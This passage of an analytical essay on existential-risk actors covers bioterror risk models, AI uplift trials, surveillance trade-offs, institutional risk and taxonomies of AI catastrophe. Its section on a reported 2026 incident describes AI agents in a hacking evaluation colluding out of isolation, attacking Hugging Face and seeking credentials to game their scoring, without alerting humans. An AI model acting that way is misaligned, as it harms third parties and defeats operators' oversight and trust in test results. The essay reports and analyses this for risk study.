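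The model assumes intent, so it can't be used to estimate how many powerful actors would want to try. Torres argued that states have no reason to want extinction. If only one in a thousand strong actors formed the intention, while all the weak ones did, the strong actors' 59 successes at five steps would fall to about 0.06, and the weak actors would account for nearly all the risk. Anyone using the model to decide which actors to fear therefore needs the kind of information about motives that Torres wanted to collect.

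Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is enormously harder than the others because nobody can calculate how a new organism would behave outside a laboratory. Montague thinks only a well-funded programme that meant to do harm could overcome this, which would rule out both poor terrorists and careless scientists. It would also undermine Torres's suspicion that error is a greater danger than terror, at least in biology. Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, but the two papers mostly agree. Montague describes Sandberg and Nelson as having found that weak actors carry most of the danger, when they found the opposite for long chains. Montague's estimate that the step is at least tens of thousands of times harder comes from theory, and nobody has measured it.

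### Whether AI is lowering the barrier

AI could help weak actors by removing steps or improving their chances at each one. In the five-step example, raising a weak actor's chance from 10% to 20% per step would multiply the expected successes by 32. Ackerman told Stone that AI could be a "force multiplier" for terrorists, who can't destroy humanity without an extreme amount of leverage.

The best direct evidence on laboratory work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, while the rest could also use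 the leading large language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group got further in 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and in a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required choosing genetic material, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

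Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. The work was also easier than it would be for a terrorist, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks, and models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

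AI helped far more with work on a computer than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The contrast suggests that AI is removing the knowledge barrier faster than the manual skill barrier. If Sandberg and Nelson are right that the hardest step limits the whole process, the laboratory result is a better guide to the present danger.

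Righetti (2025), also a senior author of the trial, tried to convert such results into a level of risk in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Righetti estimated a 0.15% chance per year that an individual or very small group would cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a fairly complex virus, and also helped with planning, the figure would rise to about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. The trial's result was far below a 10-point gain, although the top of its margin of error would just about allow one.

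In Righetti's model, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, partly because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than trained biologists. The risk therefore depends on who gains access as well as how many people do. The assumed rates of trying are at most about three people in 10 million per year, and nobody can measure them well. The epidemics in the model would most likely kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. Even the upper figure is little more than a thousandth of humanity, so an increase in this risk is not the same as an increase in the risk of extinction.

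Concentrating on lone attackers may also distort the research. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Sandberg's co-author Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, who complain that AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They think this leaves states and organised terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. Sandberg and Nelson's model gives this view some support, because AI that helps a novice a little may also help a capable organisation.

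### Protection, monitoring and their costs

Kallenborn and Ackerman want governments to secure the measures that protect humanity. A mission that has to succeed at one time and place needs much more security than a summit that can be postponed. Space agencies might have to keep some details of asteroid missions secret and look for insiders with an extreme hatred of humanity. Where possible, states should also create backups, such as by adding seed banks or encouraging allies to test their own asteroid defences. Backups protect against accidents as well as sabotage, and they don't require anyone to identify the saboteur first.

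Their other main proposal is for intelligence or police agencies to assign someone to watch for existential terrorism. Because the threat is so rare, this could be a part-time duty for specialists in mass-casualty attacks. These specialists would monitor terrorist groups that openly want existential harm, factions with that aim inside other terrorist groups, and organisations that hold active apocalyptic beliefs but have never engaged in terrorism.

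Kallenborn and Ackerman acknowledge that watching peaceful believers could violate freedom of religion and speech. It would also be very inefficient. Suppose that 20 people in a country of 200 million adults would seriously try to end the world, and that a screening method catches all 20 while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. The police would have about 200,000 innocent suspects, or 10,000 for every real one. Real methods would probably be less accurate, since apocalyptic belief predicts violence poorly. Watching for attempts to obtain dangerous materials, as counter-terrorism already does, would produce a shorter list.

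Kallenborn and Ackerman also worry about what a government might do if it believed humanity's survival was at stake. The United States used the fear of another September 11 to justify torture and two invasions, and they ask whether the fear of extinction could justify mass torture, genocide or nuclear war. A government might also exaggerate the threat as a pretext for brutality. They cite the Reichstag fire of 1933, which the Nazis used to take exclusive control of Germany, and warn that a terrorist attack could lead to lasting totalitarian rule, either because rulers exploit it or because later rulers abuse surveillance that was introduced in good faith. If such a regime spread across the world and became permanent, it would meet Torres's definition of stagnation, even if the terrorists had never come close to killing everyone.

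## Institutions and AI systems that could cause catastrophe without wanting it

Much dangerous behaviour fits neither side of Torres's division between error and terror, in which people press a doomsday button either by accident or because they want the result. Rulers who used a terrorist attack as an excuse for permanent tyranny would be hard to place, because they would act deliberately but want power, not an existential catastrophe. Similarly, if a button paid a billion dollars but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the world, someone might press it deliberately for the money without wishing anyone harm.

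Criminal law draws finer distinctions than terror and error. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law in many American states, separates harm caused on purpose, knowingly, recklessly (consciously ignoring a serious risk) and negligently (failing to notice one). Terror covers harm caused on purpose, and Torres's examples of error are mostly negligence or bad luck. This leaves out anyone who knows that harm is likely, or even certain, and carries on for another reason.

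Better training and equipment prevent accidents, but they don't stop a company that has already decided to accept a risk. A government can use taxes, fines or regulation to deter a company that wants money, but few penalties would deter someone who wants everybody to die.

Jones describes a 2020 classification by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg that partly fills the gap. Besides accidents and malice, it includes "latent" risks, in which many people cause damage without knowing it, and "commons" risks, in which they do so knowingly. Burning fossil fuels was a latent risk until scientists understood global warming, and has been a commons risk since. Torres avoided the problem by treating climate change as a context risk, but some of the organisations that contributed most to it are easy to name.

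### Kemp's "Agents of Doom"

In a 2021 article for BBC Future, Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies the collapse of societies, argued that a few powerful institutions, the "Agents of Doom", produce most catastrophic risk. Kemp returned to the idea in the 2025 book *Goliath's Curse*. CSER, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes the article's thesis that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". The Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime* (2025) quotes Kemp blaming the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil-fuel industry rather than human nature or humanity as a whole.

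Building a nuclear arsenal or an advanced AI system takes a great deal of money, a large staff and years of uninterrupted work, and few organisations have all three. Those that do can cause a catastrophe without wanting one, because they keep the profit or the military advantage while everyone shares the danger. Competition discourages any one of them from stopping, since a rival would carry on. They can also hide what they know. Fossil-fuel companies, for example, understood global warming for decades and paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it.

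Kemp's case is strongest for nuclear weapons, since nine states own all of them, and weaker for climate change. Jones reports that the richest tenth of people were responsible for 52% of carbon emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the poorest half for 7%. This supports Kemp's claim that humanity as a whole is not to blame, but the richest tenth is more than 700 million people, which is not a small, secretive group. Oil companies misled their customers and lobbied against regulation, but the customers also wanted the fuel.

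Creating a hazard is also different from being willing to use it. A state with a nuclear arsenal has built the means of killing billions of people but has strong reasons not to use all of it, while a cult that wanted to use it has no arsenal. If a well-funded laboratory invents a dangerous technique that later becomes cheap, the laboratory will share the blame for whatever follows, but somebody else may use it. So even if institutions created nearly every present danger, individuals could still cause a future catastrophe with what the institutions had made. Sandberg and Nelson's model doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes an intention to attack.

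Torres took up Kemp's idea in the 2023 chapter, asking who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened. Torres concluded that the two approaches should be used together, because humanity has to deal with both dangerous individuals and dangerous institutions.

One way to combine Kemp's and Torres's approaches is to use Sotos's two quantities, the number of entities able to end civilisation and the likelihood that each will. Kemp's institutions largely determine the number through what they invent, sell and publish, while Torres's study of motives concerns the likelihood. This division is imperfect because a nuclear-armed state is itself one of the entities, and the chance that it ends civilisation comes more from false alarms and reckless threats than from hatred of humanity. Combining the approaches also doesn't determine how a government should divide its budget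 between watching extremists and controlling powerful organisations.

Controlling them would be difficult in any case. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2022), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people from government, civil society and business. The interviewees understood the danger of concentrated power, but felt that this concentration limited what they could do about it.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that a family of ideologies, including transhumanism, drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. This differs from Kemp's explanation, because companies that only wanted profit might race whatever their founders believed. In 2016 Torres had counted anyone who would permanently prevent a transhumanist future as a possible cause of existential catastrophe,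 but by 2024 Torres was treating transhumanism as part of the danger.

### Malevolent people in power

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann took a position between Torres's and Kemp's. They pointed out that dictators such as Hitler and Stalin caused some of the worst events in history, and that this required both a powerful state and an unusual personality. They were worried about narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people coldly). People with these traits often seek power, so Althaus and Baumann wanted research on how to detect them and keep them out of power.

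When a reader asked about Torres's survey of omnicidal people, one of the two replied that people who would make the long-term future worse if they had influence are a more interesting group, partly because there are probably many more of them. Hitler, Mao and Stalin would not have wanted to destroy the world, so a search for people who would press a doomsday button would have missed them.

Screening is also far more practical for powerful posts than for a whole population. If 500 people applied for jobs with access to nuclear weapons or advanced AI, a fairly poor test that wrongly flagged one in 20 would produce about 25 false alarms. Investigators could check these individually, unlike the 200,000 innocent suspects in the earlier example of a country looking for would-be destroyers. High-security biological laboratories already screen their staff.

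But the people most worth catching would be good at deceiving the examiners, and a dictator who already controls the state won't agree to a test. Whoever ran the screening could also use it against their rivals. Personality also explains much less about an oil company's conduct than about Stalin's terror. If Kemp is right about competition, a kind chief executive may take many of the same risks as a cruel one.

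### Superintelligence as an agent

An AI system might have the power of an institution and, like a lone individual, no colleagues to object. Torres put superintelligence first in the August 2016 list of agents and called it the greatest long-term threat to human survival. In that paper, Torres classed a narrow AI system as a tool that somebody else uses, but a system with at least human-level intelligence as an agent, because it makes its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals.

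The threshold doesn't match Torres's definition, which requires only that an agent can choose its own actions. A system well below human level might do that, as a dog does. The same system could also be a terrorist's tool at one time and act on its own at another.

Torres described two ways in which a superintelligence could destroy humanity. The first is malevolence. Its programmers could make it malevolent, in which case they would be dangerous agents too, or it could become so through a mistake in its design or in how it later rewrote its own code. The second, which Torres thought more likely, is that humanity would be in the way of its goals. This possibility relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, so it doesn't guarantee good ones. In the standard example,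 a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible uses the atoms in human bodies as raw material, and a machine with the goal of ending human sadness might similarly kill everyone.

Torres listed these cases under agential terror, but the paperclip machine fits much better between error and terror. It acts knowingly, but it kills people as a side effect, not because it wants them dead. That makes it more like one of Kemp's institutions than like the Columbine killers.

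An AI system doesn't have to meet Torres's condition that an agent bent on extinction must not value its own survival. A machine could kill every human being and survive, so its concern for its own survival wouldn't protect anybody. In the same paper, Torres says that machines with very different goals would all tend to seek self-preservation. The remaining protection is that a machine has a reason to keep people alive as long as it depends on them to run its power stations.

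### Whether greater intelligence prevents mistakes

Torres also thought that a well-meaning superintelligence could end the world by accident. Bostrom had suggested that a more intelligent system would make fewer mistakes. Torres replied that human intelligence had not prevented climate change. The August paper turns this argument into an "orthogonality thesis of fallibility", which holds that being more intelligent need not mean making fewer errors.

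This evidence is poor. Chimpanzees haven't changed the climate, but they can't drill for oil, so this doesn't show that they are careful. Climate change is also an odd example of a mistake, since scientists predicted it and people kept burning fuel for their own benefit. It shows how badly billions of separate decision-makers can coordinate. A single superintelligence wouldn't have that problem, although several competing ones might.

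Torres was right about a weaker claim, that making a superintelligence friendly would not by itself make it safe. Suppose a superintelligence makes one-hundredth as many mistakes per decision as a person, but makes 10,000 times as many decisions that could end the world. It will then make 100 times as many fatal mistakes as the person. If it made only ten times as many such decisions, it would make a tenth as many fatal mistakes as the person. So the danger depends on how much power people give the system as well as on how clever it is. Human mistakes are usually survivable because each person controls little and others can step in.

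### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) made a mistake of roughly this kind at OpenAI, which was testing how well they could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked into what happened. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

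Most of the attackers wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scoring system would also read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so hundreds of capable agents had attacked another company to get round an obstacle that didn't exist. This illustrates the weaker fallibility claim well, because less skilled agents with the same false belief could have done little about it.

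The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 expressed an interest in the scoring system, and 66 also wanted login credentials or shared computing resources more generally. That is a small-scale version of the resource-seeking that Torres expected from machines with very different goals. An AI model classified the reasoning, and METR didn't have time to check the results closely.

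The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. None alerted a human, though METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. They broke rules to pass a test, and the motives METR recorded didn't include harming anyone, so their conduct was neither accidental nor malicious.

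Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results would help the others. AI agents can run as thousands of copies with similar goals, so indifference to one's own survival may be much more common among them than among the human groups that Torres considered.

The incident is evidence that AI systems can cooperate on a large scale against their operators' wishes without any hostile goal, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing they are known to have obtained could have killed large numbers of people. METR's inquiry also covered only part of what happened. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, noted that, by OpenAI's account, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that a break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after the period under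 study.

The motives of AI agents can be easier to study than those of terrorists. Torres had to guess from diaries and manifestos what the Columbine killers would have done with a doomsday button, while METR had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. Written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives a system's behaviour. But with an AI system, unlike a cult, researchers can also change the training and see whether the behaviour changes.

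### Classifying AI catastrophes by who intended them

Other researchers have classified AI risks by actor and intention, apparently without drawing on Torres. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, built a decision tree for any harm that AI causes to a whole society. It asks whether one unified group created the AI, whether that group expected it to have a major impact, whether it expected harm, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state. The answers lead to six types:

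- diffusion of responsibility, where no single group is accountable
- effects that are bigger than the creators expected
- effects that are worse than they expected
- wilful indifference, where creators knowingly allow harm while pursuing something else, such as profit
- weaponisation by criminals
- weaponisation by states

Torres's scheme has no category for wilful indifference. It also omits diffusion of responsibility, which Critch and Russell illustrate with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt AI managers because they are faster and cheaper, and competitors that keep human managers fail. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they can mine, manufacture and transport everything they need without people. They gradually use up the farmland, water and air that humans depend on, and by then nobody can shut them down. This takes Kemp's point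 about competition a step further, since even the people who nominally run the companies have lost control.

Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers only events that kill all or nearly all humans. It classifies them first by whether anyone intended to kill, and if so, whether that was a state, an institution, individuals or an AI system. Its hypothetical individuals want to avenge environmental damage, end human suffering or feel powerful, which are close to motives on Torres's lists. It also includes a motive missing from Torres's 2016 list, the wish to give AI a fresh start without humans.

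Neither work cites Torres. Critch and Tsimerman cite *TASRA*, and Critch and Russell cite a 2015 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which Torres had also used. The similarities therefore seem to come from independent work with one shared source. Later researchers have built on the same questions. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database drawn from earlier classifications, includes *TASRA*. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses intent and the responsible entity as two of its seven dimensions.

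Applied to some imagined catastrophes that kill everyone, the three schemes give roughly these results:

| Catastrophe | Torres | Critch and Russell | Critch and Tsimerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to kill everyone | Terror | Criminal weaponisation | Intentional, by individuals |
| A state's AI weapons start a war that nobody survives | Error | State weaponisation | Intentional, by a state |
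| A company knowingly sells AI with fatal side effects | No clear place | Wilful indifference | Unintentional |
| Automated companies use up what people need to live | No clear place | Diffusion of responsibility | Unintentional |
| A superintelligence kills people for raw materials | Terror | Depends on what its makers expected | Intentional, by AI |
| A friendly superintelligence makes a fatal mistake | Error | Worse than expected | Unintentional |

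Critch and Tsimerman classify the war differently from Torres because they borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent. If someone means to kill some people and the killing spreads to nearly everyone, Critch and Tsimerman count the whole event as intentional. Torres would call it error, because the state wanted victory, not extinction. Torres's label is useful for drawing attention to the state's miscalculation, while Critch and Tsimerman's is useful for drawing attention to its decision to start killing.

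Critch and Tsimerman's scheme covers every case only because "unintentional" includes both honest accidents and companies that knew the danger and ignored it. *TASRA* separates those two cases, but its weakness is that it considers only the people who made the AI. It would probably classify a far larger version of the Hugging Face attack as worse than expected, and the agents' knowledge that they were breaking the rules would make no difference. Under Torres's definition of an agent, the AI agents can have acted deliberately while the company that ran them made a mistake. That describes the event more accurately, though a court can fine only the company.
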